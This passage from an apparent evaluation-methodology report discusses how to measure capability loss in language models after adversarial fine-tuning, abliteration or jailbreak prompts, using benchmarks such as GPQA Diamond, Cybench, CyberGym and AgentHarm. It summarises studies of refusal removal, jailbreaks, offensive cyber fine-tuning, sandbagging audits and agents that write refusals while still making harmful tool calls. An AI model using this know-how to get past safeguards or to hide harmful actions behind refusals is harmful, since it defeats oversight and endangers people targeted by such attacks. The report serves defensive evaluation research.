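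ARC Challenge sometimes shows a larger loss than MMLU, even though MMLU includes university-level questions. When Halloran fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, its score fell by 20% on ARC Challenge and 15% on MMLU. The gap is wider after correcting for guessing, as the model kept 63% of its above-chance score on ARC Challenge and 76% on MMLU. All three instruction-following models lost proportionally more on ARC Challenge than on MMLU, while all three reasoning models lost more on MMLU.

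The scoring method probably accounts for part of this. At 53.7%, Llama-3.1-8B was in the range where ARC Challenge scores are sensitive to changes in ability. With the options shown, it would have started closer to 80%, and the formula predicts a smaller fall for the same loss of ability. The easy test for this model was CyberSecEval 3, where the original model already gave useful help with 98.1% of the requests, so the score had almost no room to rise. It could have fallen further than it did, to 97.7%, but this is weak evidence that the model lost nothing, because its summaries became much worse.

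After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B lost 16% of its ARC Challenge score, but its success rate at writing jailbreaks against the Qwen target more than doubled. The original model refused 80.5% of StrongREJECT's requests, so the fine-tuned model could have become less able and still succeeded more often because it tried more often. A helpful-only version of the original model would be a better baseline.

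Whether a test is too easy therefore depends on the model and the scoring method, and an evaluator can check by running the original model first. On a four-option test, a baseline score between about 40% and 85% works well. According to the formula with guessing included, a small loss of ability in that range changes the score at least 64% as much as it would at the most sensitive point. Above about 95%, the test is useful mainly for detecting severe damage.

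Hiding the answer options would bring many strong models back into that range, but it is a poor way to make the test harder. The test becomes harder because some questions can't be answered properly without seeing the options, so part of any change in the score would reflect how the model rates the wording of the options rather than what it knows about science.

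## Using GPQA Diamond and other hard question sets

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. For many open models it is a better test of capability regression than ARC Challenge, because the original model gets a fair share of the questions wrong and usually has to reason at length to get the others right. It doesn't suit the best models of late 2026, which score about 96%, or some small models, which do little better than guessing.

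### How people tested the questions

GPQA Diamond is the hardest part of the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark (GPQA), a set of 448 questions written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even though they could search the web freely and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

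According to Vals AI's results page, *GPQA Diamond*, a question qualified for Diamond only if the experts who checked it answered correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. The first condition removes questions whose official answer is doubtful, and the second removes questions that a clever outsider can work out or look up. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives the 65% and 34% as human scores on Diamond, but they are scores on the larger collection. They are a poor guide to human performance on Diamond because its questions were selected by how people answered them. An evaluator measuring regression can ignore them, since the baseline is the original model's score.

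Web search helps little because the answer usually isn't written down anywhere. In one question, the solver is given the lifetimes of two unstable quantum states and must choose which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. A search quickly turns up the uncertainty principle, but the solver still has to see that it applies, work out how uncertain each state's energy is from its short lifetime, and compare the result with the options.

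### Why written reasoning matters

A question that takes many steps gives a damaged model many chances to go wrong. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability q, needs n correct steps, and guesses among four options if it makes a mistake. Then

expected score = qⁿ + (1 − qⁿ) / 4

If fine-tuning lowers q from 0.98 to 0.95, the score on two-step questions falls from 97% to 93%, and the score on ten-step questions falls from 86% to 70%. Real models sometimes correct their mistakes, which would shrink the gap between these two drops. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuning makes every step a little less reliable. If it erased one fact instead, a short question about that fact would reveal the loss as well as a long one.

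This sensitivity depends on letting the model reason before it answers. Vals AI prompts the model to reason step by step and then give its answer in a fixed phrase. The example prompt in Inspect's *GPQA*, part of the UK government's open evaluation software, limits the reply to a single letter. A reasoning model can still work through the problem before replying, but an ordinary model has to answer at once, so the test depends much more on recall and quick judgement.

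Running the test with and without reasoning can show what kind of ability the model lost. Suppose the original model scores 45% when it answers immediately and 70% when it reasons first, while the fine-tuned copy scores 44% and 50%. The copy has kept nearly all of its accuracy without reasoning, but reasoning now adds 6 points instead of 25. This comparison would have quantified the damage in the R1 case.

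### Recall and reasoning under prompt attacks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this difference for jailbreak prompts. At Anthropic, they applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to the much stronger Opus 4.6, and compared each model's accuracy with and without them. The five benchmarks, all multiple-choice, were GPQA Diamond, the biology part of WMDP, a virology test, and two tests of laboratory work called ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios.

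For each jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for wording that works. Anyone who tests a fine-tuned model this way should also test the original model in the same ten ways and keep its best score. Otherwise, luck will inflate only the fine-tuned model's score and hide part of the loss.

To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues measured how much higher the models' best accuracy was when they reasoned first than when they answered immediately, without any jailbreak. This "reasoning gap" was 1 percentage point on WMDP biology, 7 on ProtocolQA, 7 on the virology test, 17 on CloningScenarios and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Under the jailbreaks, the models lost an average of 12.0% of their baseline accuracy on WMDP biology and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Both tests have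 four options per question, so correcting for guessing would make both losses larger.

For the three strongest models, ranking the benchmarks by reasoning gap gave almost the same order as ranking them by capability loss, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.60 for Sonnet 4 and 0.30 for Haiku 4.5, which lost between 26% and 35% on every benchmark.

Five benchmarks are too few to be conclusive. Of their 120 possible orders, five would give a correlation of 0.90 or more, so chance alone would produce one that high about 4% of the time. The three strongest models were also tested on the same benchmarks under the same jailbreaks, so their results are not independent confirmations. The benchmarks differ in subject, question length and answer format as well as in how much reasoning they require. Zhu and colleagues call the result suggestive. They think that handling a jailbreak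 may use up capacity the model needs for reasoning, and that small errors then compound, but they did not test this explanation.

Stronger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. Averaged over all jailbreaks and benchmarks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6's losses ranged from about 0% to 25%, depending on the benchmark. Opus 4.6 was both the more capable model and the only one the researchers ran at maximum thinking effort, so this comparison can't separate the effects of capability and thinking effort.

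These jailbreak results apply to fine-tuning only by analogy. A jailbreak adds material to every question that the model has to work through, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. Haiku 4.5 often failed because it couldn't decipher the question through the jailbreak, a problem that doesn't arise with fine-tuning because the question stays the same. The percentages therefore don't show how much capability a model would lose after adversarial fine-tuning, and strong models may not be as resilient to fine-tuning as they are to jailbreak prompts.

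The reasoning gap is more useful because it describes the tests as well as the attack. If a model can answer WMDP biology questions almost as well without reasoning, it could lose much of its reasoning ability and still score nearly as well.

### When one hard test is enough

Even two hard tests can show different losses for the same model. In a 2026 study by Sel and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model kept about 85% of its MMLU-Pro score after fine-tuning but fell to chance on GPQA Diamond, while larger models lost little.

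A model that falls to chance has lost everything the test could measure, but for a small model that may not be much. A model that starts at 35% on GPQA Diamond reaches the 25% chance level after losing 10 points. MMLU-Pro is broader, with 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, and guessing scores only about 10% on it, so a small model has further to fall. Part of the contrast between the two tests may therefore come from GPQA Diamond's higher chance level rather than from special damage to scientific reasoning.

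TamperBench seems at first to contradict this. Hossain and colleagues found that large losses on MMLU-Pro usually came with losses on four other tests, which cover instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding. Across 48 combinations of six models and eight attacks, MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10% in 28, and scores on each of the other tests fell by at least that much in 22 to 25 of those 28.

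The two findings are compatible. A model that keeps 85% of its MMLU-Pro score is past the 10% loss threshold, so an evaluator relying on MMLU-Pro would have detected the capability loss but badly underestimated its size on hard science questions. TamperBench does not include GPQA, so it can't show how often this happens.

In TamperBench, scores on WMDP and on MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks, tended to fall when MMLU-Pro scores fell, but by less. Changes in scores on LAB-Bench, the biology benchmark that includes ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, showed no relation to changes in MMLU-Pro scores. Models of this size may score too close to chance on LAB-Bench for a loss to show. The 28 cases come from only six models, so the percentages could be different for another six.

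A drop on one hard test is enough to show that fine-tuning damaged a model, provided that the original model's score was well within the test's useful range and the drop is too large to be chance. A stable score on one test doesn't show that the model is intact. OpenAI's statement that gpt-oss maintained its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA is more reassuring than the same statement about ARC Challenge would be, but performance on hard science questions is weak evidence that a model can still write working code or follow a long list of instructions.

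To support a claim of no loss, an evaluator needs GPQA Diamond or something equally hard, MMLU-Pro for breadth, and at least one test where the model writes out an answer instead of choosing a letter. In TamperBench, changes on the instruction-following and conversation tests had a rank correlation of 0.92, so running both adds little, and the compute is better used on a coding or mathematics test.

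### Which models GPQA Diamond still suits

The scores below come from Vals AI's results as of September 2026. The last column shows the predicted drop in each score if the model lost one unit of ability, roughly the gap between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The predictions use the formula of Ho and colleagues, with guessing included and the steepness set to 1.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Predicted fall |
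|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.6 Mini | 32.1% | 4 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 44.2% | 11 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.0% | 13 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68.9% | 18 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.5% | 18 points |
| Inkling | 87.1% | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 7 points |

GPQA Diamond works best for models like the two gpt-oss releases. For Jamba 1.6 Mini, the predicted drop is about nine correct answers out of 198 questions, which is easy to mistake for chance variation, so MMLU-Pro is the better choice for models of that strength.

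Published GPQA Diamond scores are also more consistent than those for ARC Challenge. Vals AI's scores for gpt-oss-120b and Inkling are within 2 points of the developers'. Epoch AI, a research group, compared developers' scores with its own runs for models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that most agreed closely. A published score is therefore a useful check that the test is set up properly, though it doesn't replace a fresh run.

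GPQA Diamond now has the same weakness as ARC Challenge for the strongest models, which get nearly every question right. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. The highest score Artificial Analysis lists is now 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, which got about seven questions wrong. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the benchmark from its main index as "saturated", and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models.

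Both organisations want to rank the best models, so their decisions matter less to someone who is fine-tuning gpt-oss. But smaller models now score highly too. Qwen 3.8 27B, which has about a quarter as many weights as gpt-oss-120b, scored 88.9%. As models of this size become common targets for fine-tuning, more evaluators will have to deal with scores near the test's ceiling.

Asking each question several times can recover some sensitivity. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, grouped into families of four related versions. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related versions, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

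An evaluator could score GPQA Diamond in a similar way, counting a question only if the model gets it right in all four attempts. If errors were independent, a drop in single-attempt accuracy from 98% to 95% would become a drop from 92% to 81% on this stricter score. In practice a model tends to miss the same questions every time, so the stricter score would magnify the drop less than this, and it takes four times as much compute.

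### Humanity's Last Exam and HLE-Diamond

The best-known harder replacement is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. According to Scale Labs, 24% are multiple-choice and 14% require the model to understand an image. The questions that aren't multiple-choice need a short written answer, so a model that only guessed would score about 5%, assuming five options per multiple-choice question.

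Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's tests and 55.5% on HLE in a run by Artificial Analysis. If both tests were equally steep, losing one unit of ability would lower its score by about 9 points on GPQA Diamond and 24 on HLE. HLE's greater sensitivity disappears for weaker models. It was designed to be too hard for the leading models of early 2025, so a small open model will probably score too close to zero for any loss to show.

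HLE also has errors in its answer key. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions have wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. This is a serious problem for ranking the best models, because it lowers the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly.

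Wrong answers in the key matter less when comparing one model before and after fine-tuning. Suppose 29% of the key is wrong and the model never happens to match the wrong answers. If it can correctly answer 60% of the questions before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, it will score about 43% and then 28%. The measured drop is 14 points instead of 20, but the model retains 67% of its original score either way. This no longer holds if the original model has memorised the key, including its mistakes, because it then gets credit for answers that reasoning would not produce.

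HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of HLE from the same makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Artificial Analysis, which includes it in the current version of its index, describes it as 1,000 questions that need written answers, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. An evaluator can report retention separately for each half to see whether fine-tuning hurt reasoning more than recall, without comparing benchmarks that differ in many other ways.

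HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include images. Artificial Analysis gives models that can't process images only the text but still grades them on all 1,000, so such a model can hardly score above 73%. For a before-and-after comparison of one of these models, it makes more sense to use only the other 728 questions. The same judge also needs to grade the written answers of both the original and the fine-tuned model. An HLE-Diamond score for the fine-tuned model isn't comparable with an HLE score for the original, because the questions differ.

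For most open models that researchers fine-tune today, GPQA Diamond is still the more practical choice. HLE-Diamond is worth the extra trouble when the original model scores above about 90% on GPQA Diamond.

### Questions the model has already seen

Public test questions, including GPQA Diamond's, can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Vals AI and Inspect, for example, both print the question about quantum states on open web pages, where anyone collecting training text could pick it up.

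If the original model was trained on the questions in pretraining, the measured loss can be wrong even though the fine-tuned copy started with the same advantage. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without reasoning, so it may keep its score after fine-tuning has damaged its reasoning, and the loss will look too small. Fine-tuning might also disturb the memorised answers, in which case the loss will look too large. An evaluator who sees only the two scores can't tell which has happened.

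Test questions in the fine-tuning data are a more serious problem because they raise only the score after the attack. Suppose a model scores 70% before an attack and would score 50% afterwards on questions it had never seen. If the attacker's data included 66 of the 198 questions and the model now gets 95% of those right, its overall score will be 65%, and a loss of 20 points will look like a loss of 5. OpenAI trained its biology version of gpt-oss on GPQA's biology questions, so that model's score could be inflated in this way.

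An evaluator who has the fine-tuning data can search it for the test questions and remove any matches from the test. When the overlap is limited to one subject, as in OpenAI's case, scores in the other subjects provide a partial check. The physics and chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond would show a general loss of reasoning even if fine-tuning had inflated the biology score.

Small changes to the questions also help detect memorised answers. The evaluator can shuffle the options, which defeats a model that has memorised only the letter, or change the numbers in a problem so that the old answer is wrong. A model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer instead of working out the new one. An expert has to check the new answers, and the original model must take the same altered test.

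Private questions give the strongest protection against contamination. To prevent gaming, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private test sets in its index to 40% when it dropped GPQA Diamond. An evaluator can write a small set of similar questions and never publish them. If a model's score falls after fine-tuning from 70% to 65% on GPQA Diamond but from 70% to 50% on the private questions, contamination is a likely explanation for the difference. When someone else has released a fine-tuned model without its training data, a comparison like this may be the only check available.

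## Using agentic security benchmarks

An agentic security benchmark gives a model tools, usually including a command line, and a security task that takes many steps. Software called a harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output, and the model then writes its next command. The run ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of time, turns or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

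Agentic security benchmarks depend on abilities that multiple-choice questions barely test. The model has to write tool calls in a format the harness accepts, keep track of many earlier steps, notice when a command has failed, and plan several steps ahead. Fine-tuning could damage any of these abilities without changing the model's score on GPQA Diamond.

### How small losses add up

If a single mistake ruins a task, small drops in the success rate per step compound. As in the error-ratio example, a fall from 98% to 95% success per step lowers the chance of finishing a 20-step task from 67% to 36%. Over 32 steps, the chance falls from 52% to 19%.

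This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Real agents can often see that something went wrong and try again. If the model gets a step right with probability q, notices half of its failed steps and gets one more try at each of those, its success per step becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.5 × q

and it finishes 81% of 20-step tasks when q is 98% and 59% when q is 95%. Retrying softens the loss, but only if the ability to notice mistakes survives the fine-tuning. A model that falls to 95% per step and also stops noticing its mistakes goes from 81% to 36%, a larger loss than the simple calculation predicts.

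Errors tend to cluster in certain tasks. Suppose a model fails every step of 5% of its tasks, perhaps because it can't use one tool, and completes every step of the rest. Its average success per step is 95%, and it finishes 95% of its tasks. It would finish fewer if the same number of failed steps were spread across more tasks. An evaluator therefore can't work out an agent's capability loss from its accuracy on short questions and has to run the agent on full tasks.

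Many evaluations also let the agent attempt a task several times. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses pass@10, which counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts, each up to 15 minutes long, succeeds. This is realistic for an attacker who can keep trying, but it can understate the loss from fine-tuning. If fine-tuning halves the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 10%, and attempts are independent, pass@10 falls only from 89% to 65%. When success is rarer, pass@10 tracks the loss more closely. If the single-attempt rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, pass@10 also nearly halves, from 9.6% to 4.9%.

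Repeated attempts usually aren't independent, because a model tends to fail in the same way each time. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues allowed for this with the formula

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the success rate of one attempt and α is 1 if attempts are independent and smaller if they resemble each other. With an α of 0.5, ten attempts are worth about three independent ones. Fitting the formula to gpt-oss, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of their professional-level challenges. A report should give the single-attempt rate as well as pass@k, since fine-tuning could change how similar the attempts are as well as how often they succeed.

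### Tests of offensive skill

In the most direct tests of an attacker's gain or loss, the agent has to find or exploit weaknesses in isolated systems. In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, the agent proves it has solved the problem by recovering a hidden string of text, the flag. Cybench has 40 professional-level CTF challenges and InterCode's CTF set has 79 tasks, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by government testers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a 39-challenge version of Cybench in which the agent may submit up to three answers, and averages the results of three separate runs.

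*Abliterated, but Better?* describes CyberGym and CVE-Bench, two benchmarks that use flaws from real software. In the standard version of CyberGym, the agent receives a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the unrepaired program but not in the repaired one. CVE-Bench tests the agent on each of 40 flaws in web applications, both with and without a description of the flaw, and automatically checks whether the agent succeeded.

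Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which an agent must chain many steps together. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses one called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

| Test | Size | Measure | High score from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
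| Cybench | 40 challenges | Share of flags found | 100%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks | Share of flaws triggered | 85.6%, GPT-5.5 Cyber |
| CVE-Bench | 80 tasks | Share of successful exploits | 52.5%, a hosted DeepSeek model |
| The Last Ones | 32 steps | Steps completed, or full completions | 6 of 10 attempts completed, Claude Mythos Preview |

The CyberGym score comes from *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which reports a slightly lower score of 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The result on The Last Ones comes from AISI and was reported by Shah in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The CVE-Bench figure is the best result in a study that tested only two model families, so stronger models would probably score higher.

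Cybench can no longer detect small losses in the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that scores on the older cyber benchmarks were close to their maximum, while scores on ExploitBench and ExploitGym could still rise. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on both newer benchmarks, and its later model Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on them, which leaves room for a loss to show in the scores. But most research on adversarial fine-tuning uses much smaller models, for which Cybench may still be difficult.

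If a model scores lower on any of these tests after fine-tuning, it has become less useful for attacking computer systems, provided that both it and the original model tried the tasks. Refusals are a bigger problem with closed models than with open ones. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), five of seven closed models refused every request to demonstrate or exploit a flaw. Of the three open models, GLM 5.3 refused nothing and the other two refused five and ten requests. For many open models, the released version is therefore a sound baseline on offensive tests, but the evaluator should still count its refusals.

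### Harmful tasks and injected instructions

AgentHarm measures whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks and how well it does them. It has 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks in 11 categories, according to *Owner-Harm* (2026). Evaluators report a refusal rate and an average harm score, which developers want to be low.

A change in the harm score is hard to interpret without the refusal rate. In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harm score of 0.277 and refused 52.6% of the harmful requests. If refusals score zero, it averaged 0.58 on the tasks it attempted. If fine-tuning then cut refusals to 5% and raised the harm score to 0.38, the model would be more capable of harm overall, but its average on attempted tasks would have fallen to 0.40, a loss of about a third. The tasks it used to refuse may also be harder, so the 176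 harmless tasks give a cleaner measure of competence.

Refusal rates from ordinary conversation don't carry over to agents. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B refused between 94% and 97% of AgentHarm's harmful requests in conversation. Across the models in the study, refusals became less common when the model had access to tools, and even less common when its instructions called for a tool action. A model can also write a refusal and still make the harmful tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. A judge that reads only the text would count these as refusals, so the evaluator has to score the actions.

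AgentDojo tests whether an agent ignores instructions planted in the material it reads, such as an email or a web page. *Owner-Harm* reports that AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, in settings such as banking and travel, and 27 planted ones. Evaluators report the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the share of planted instructions it resists.

Security and capability can move in opposite directions, so a fall in an agent's resistance to attacks doesn't necessarily mean it has lost capability. Suppose an agent tries to follow 60% of planted instructions and carries out 80% of those, so that 48% of attacks succeed. If fine-tuning cuts the 80% to 40% and leaves the 60% unchanged, only 24% of attacks succeed, and the damaged agent looks twice as secure. The part of AgentDojo that is useful for measuring capability regression is its ordinary tasks, run without planted instructions.

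### OpenAI's cyber tests and the floor effect

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most thorough public attempt to improve an open model's hacking skill by adversarial fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 CTF challenges, including high-school and university-level problems, and gave it a terminal and a web browser. They used Cybench, minus a few challenges that overlapped with their other sets, to decide when to stop training, and reserved professional-level challenges for the final test.

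After the training, the score on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat OpenAI's o3 on any of the cyber tests. The researchers also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four points.

The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. The browser didn't help much either. Even after training with it, the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from weak general skill as an agent. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, wrote tool calls the software couldn't read, and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and Wallace and colleagues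 were not surprised that a few hundred security challenges added little.

Performance on the professional challenges showed no sign of capability regression, but the training procedure was designed to avoid it. Using Cybench to decide when to stop helps prevent training from continuing after it starts to reduce capability. The result shows what a careful and well-funded attacker can expect. An attacker who trains for a fixed time without checking agentic performance could end up with a less capable model.

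The study also included five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% on them unless it received hints. Scores can't fall below zero, so the ranges could not have detected any loss of capability, a problem known as a floor effect.

A model that scores zero may still have some ability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing 30 attempts in a row. In that case, fine-tuning could remove even that small ability without changing the score of 0 out of 30.

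One remedy is to count completed steps instead of completed tasks. AISI records how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes, averaged over ten runs. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. If fine-tuning made it stall at step 7, the average would fall even though neither version finishes the task. But each step depends on the earlier ones, so the test can't measure ability on steps past the point where the original model stalls. AISI also points out that the record of steps alone can't show whether a model stalls because it lacks security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. Reading the transcripts, as OpenAI did, can help distinguish the two.

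Hints also raise a score above zero, as they did for gpt-oss. The original and fine-tuned models need to get the same hints, and their scores then depend partly on how well each uses them. gpt-oss often failed to use its hints, so a drop in a hinted score could mean that fine-tuning made the model worse at following instructions.

Extra runs make rare successes easier to detect, but they add to the cost. AISI estimates that one run of 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the fine-tuned copy costs as much to run as the original, ten runs before fine-tuning and ten after would cost about $920 with GLM-5.2 and $24 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

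Open models have also improved since OpenAI's study. TechInformed reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 has completed a simulated network attack. A cyber range that could not measure capability loss in gpt-oss may therefore work well for a newer model.

### How much direct evidence exists

Very few studies have measured agentic performance before and after adversarial fine-tuning. Most studies use questions with short answers, such as the MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC Easy and HellaSwag benchmarks used by Zloczower and colleagues. Halloran's security tests are closer to agentic tasks, but they score what a model writes, not how it uses tools. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that training models not to refuse particularly hurt performance on agentic tasks such as InterCode CTF. Two of its models that were fine-tuned for harmless purposes lost 11 points on InterCode CTF while their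 GPQA Diamond scores rose.

Two studies from 2026 add evidence from models that third parties had altered to remove refusals. Some of these models are "abliterated", meaning someone edited their weights to suppress refusals. The model publishers' labels don't establish exactly what they changed, so the studies are not clean tests of fine-tuning.

*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four original models with uncensored versions on 30 small tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code or writing a security report. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers measured success and also scored "grounding" from 0 to 5, based on whether the agent read the right file and correctly named the file, the relevant part of the code, the problem and the evidence.

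| Model | Success, original | Success, uncensored | Grounding, original | Grounding, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% | 0.0% | 2.80 | 0.21 |

The Llama result is the clearest case of agentic damage. The drop from five successes in 150 runs to none is weak evidence, but there is little doubt about the damage because grounding almost disappeared and runs that failed because of tool use rose from 35 to 124. The altered model could no longer work reliably in this harness, which a multiple-choice test would probably not have revealed.

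Qwen's drop from eight successes to three could easily be chance, and its grounding score didn't change. Partial credit distinguishes Qwen from Llama because it isn't near the lowest possible score, whereas success rates alone would suggest that the two models had similar losses. None of the models solved any of the 12 hardest tasks, so two-fifths of the benchmark couldn't show a loss in any of them.

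The gains for Gemma are harder to explain. The 31B models never refused, so greater willingness can't be the reason, and both uncensored versions did much better on ordinary coding tasks too. In early trials with a stricter harness, the official models often listed the same files repeatedly or wrote malformed tool calls, so the uncensored versions may have suited the harness better. Whatever the cause, the official models scored so low that retention is meaningless (it would be 2,100% for the 31B model).

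*Abliterated, but Better?* used larger models and harder tests, comparing DeepSeek and GLM models with abliterated versions on 78 CVE-Bench tasks and 120 CyberGym tasks. The researchers ran one set of models on machines they controlled. They also analysed an outside company's results for hosted versions, which were run with different agent software and limits. The table gives the number of tasks each original and abliterated model solved.

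| Model and test | Controlled machines | Hosted services |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 17 → 14 | 42 → 31 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 23 → 23 | 29 → 33 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 17 → 19 | 64 → 62 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 22 → 36 | 69 → 56 |

The altered GLM model solved 64% more CyberGym tasks than the original in one setting and 19% fewer in the other. Both settings used the same tasks, so task difficulty can't explain the difference. The altered models on the hosted services may have had different weights from those on the controlled machines, and the serving set-up, harness and scoring also differed. Neither result is a reliable estimate of how removing refusals affects GLM.

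In most of these comparisons, the set-up affected the results more than the alteration did. The original DeepSeek model solved 17 CyberGym tasks in one setting, and its hosted counterpart solved 64 in the other. Results from CTF competitions and benchmarks show a similar pattern. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) concludes that putting a model in an agentic harness improves its performance more than moving to the next generation of models. An evaluator who runs the original in one harness and the fine-tuned copy in another could therefore measure a large loss or gain that comes from the harness rather than the fine-tuning.

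Greater reasoning effort may make a capability loss easier to see. On controlled machines at the usual high setting, the original DeepSeek model solved 17 CVE-Bench tasks and the altered version solved 14. At the maximum setting, the original solved 22 and the altered version solved 14, so the relative drop grew from 18% to 36%. This resembles the pattern in which a damaged model gains less from reasoning before it answers. But the original's improvement could be chance, and the researchers treat this comparison as exploratory.

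These studies don't support a general figure for how much agentic capability altered models lose. The altered Llama lost most of its ability to use tools, but many altered models work about as well as their originals. There is even less evidence on adversarial fine-tuning in particular, and the best-documented case, gpt-oss, showed no loss.

### A 40% loss under prompt attacks

Zhu and colleagues report a larger average loss in a preliminary experiment with jailbreak prompts. They used an internal benchmark in which an agent works on open-ended biology tasks by calling tools, delegating parts of the work to other agents and combining the results into a final answer. The model was a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.6, so refusals shouldn't explain a lower score.

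Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6% on 30 tasks. Across nine jailbreaks, it lost an average of 40.0% of that score, which leaves about 35%. The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak, so an attacker who could choose the least damaging one would lose almost no performance. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost between 8% and 15%.

The experiment has two main limits. Some of the attacks required the agent to write in an unusual way throughout the task, but it did so only part of the time. The 40% figure therefore describes agents that partly complied with the attack, not the effect of a fully optimised attack. The researchers also had to adapt prompts designed for single questions to an agent that works over many steps, and another adaptation might preserve more capability. One attack that barely lowered performance on question sets lowered it much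 more here, which they attribute to interference with the task instructions rather than a loss of ability.

Like the jailbreak results on question sets, this is only indirect evidence about adversarial fine-tuning. The comparison suggests that a disturbance with a modest effect on single questions can have a much larger effect on a long task, as would be expected if errors compound. It is not a reason to expect a 40% loss from fine-tuning.

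### Fine-tuning on agent data

Some fine-tuning makes a model a better agent but less safe. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (August 2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues trained small open models on harmless examples of web browsing, then tested them on ordinary web tasks and on a separate set of harmful ones.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
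|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.7% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |

Qwen refused more harmful tasks after training but completed four times as many, so the increase must come from completing a much larger share of the tasks it attempted. Llama refused fewer, but that explains only part of its increase. Before training, it completed about 35% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse. At that rate, the fall in refusals alone would have raised its overall completion rate from 23.8% to about 32%. The rest of the rise to 61.9% comes from completing a larger share of the tasks it attempted.

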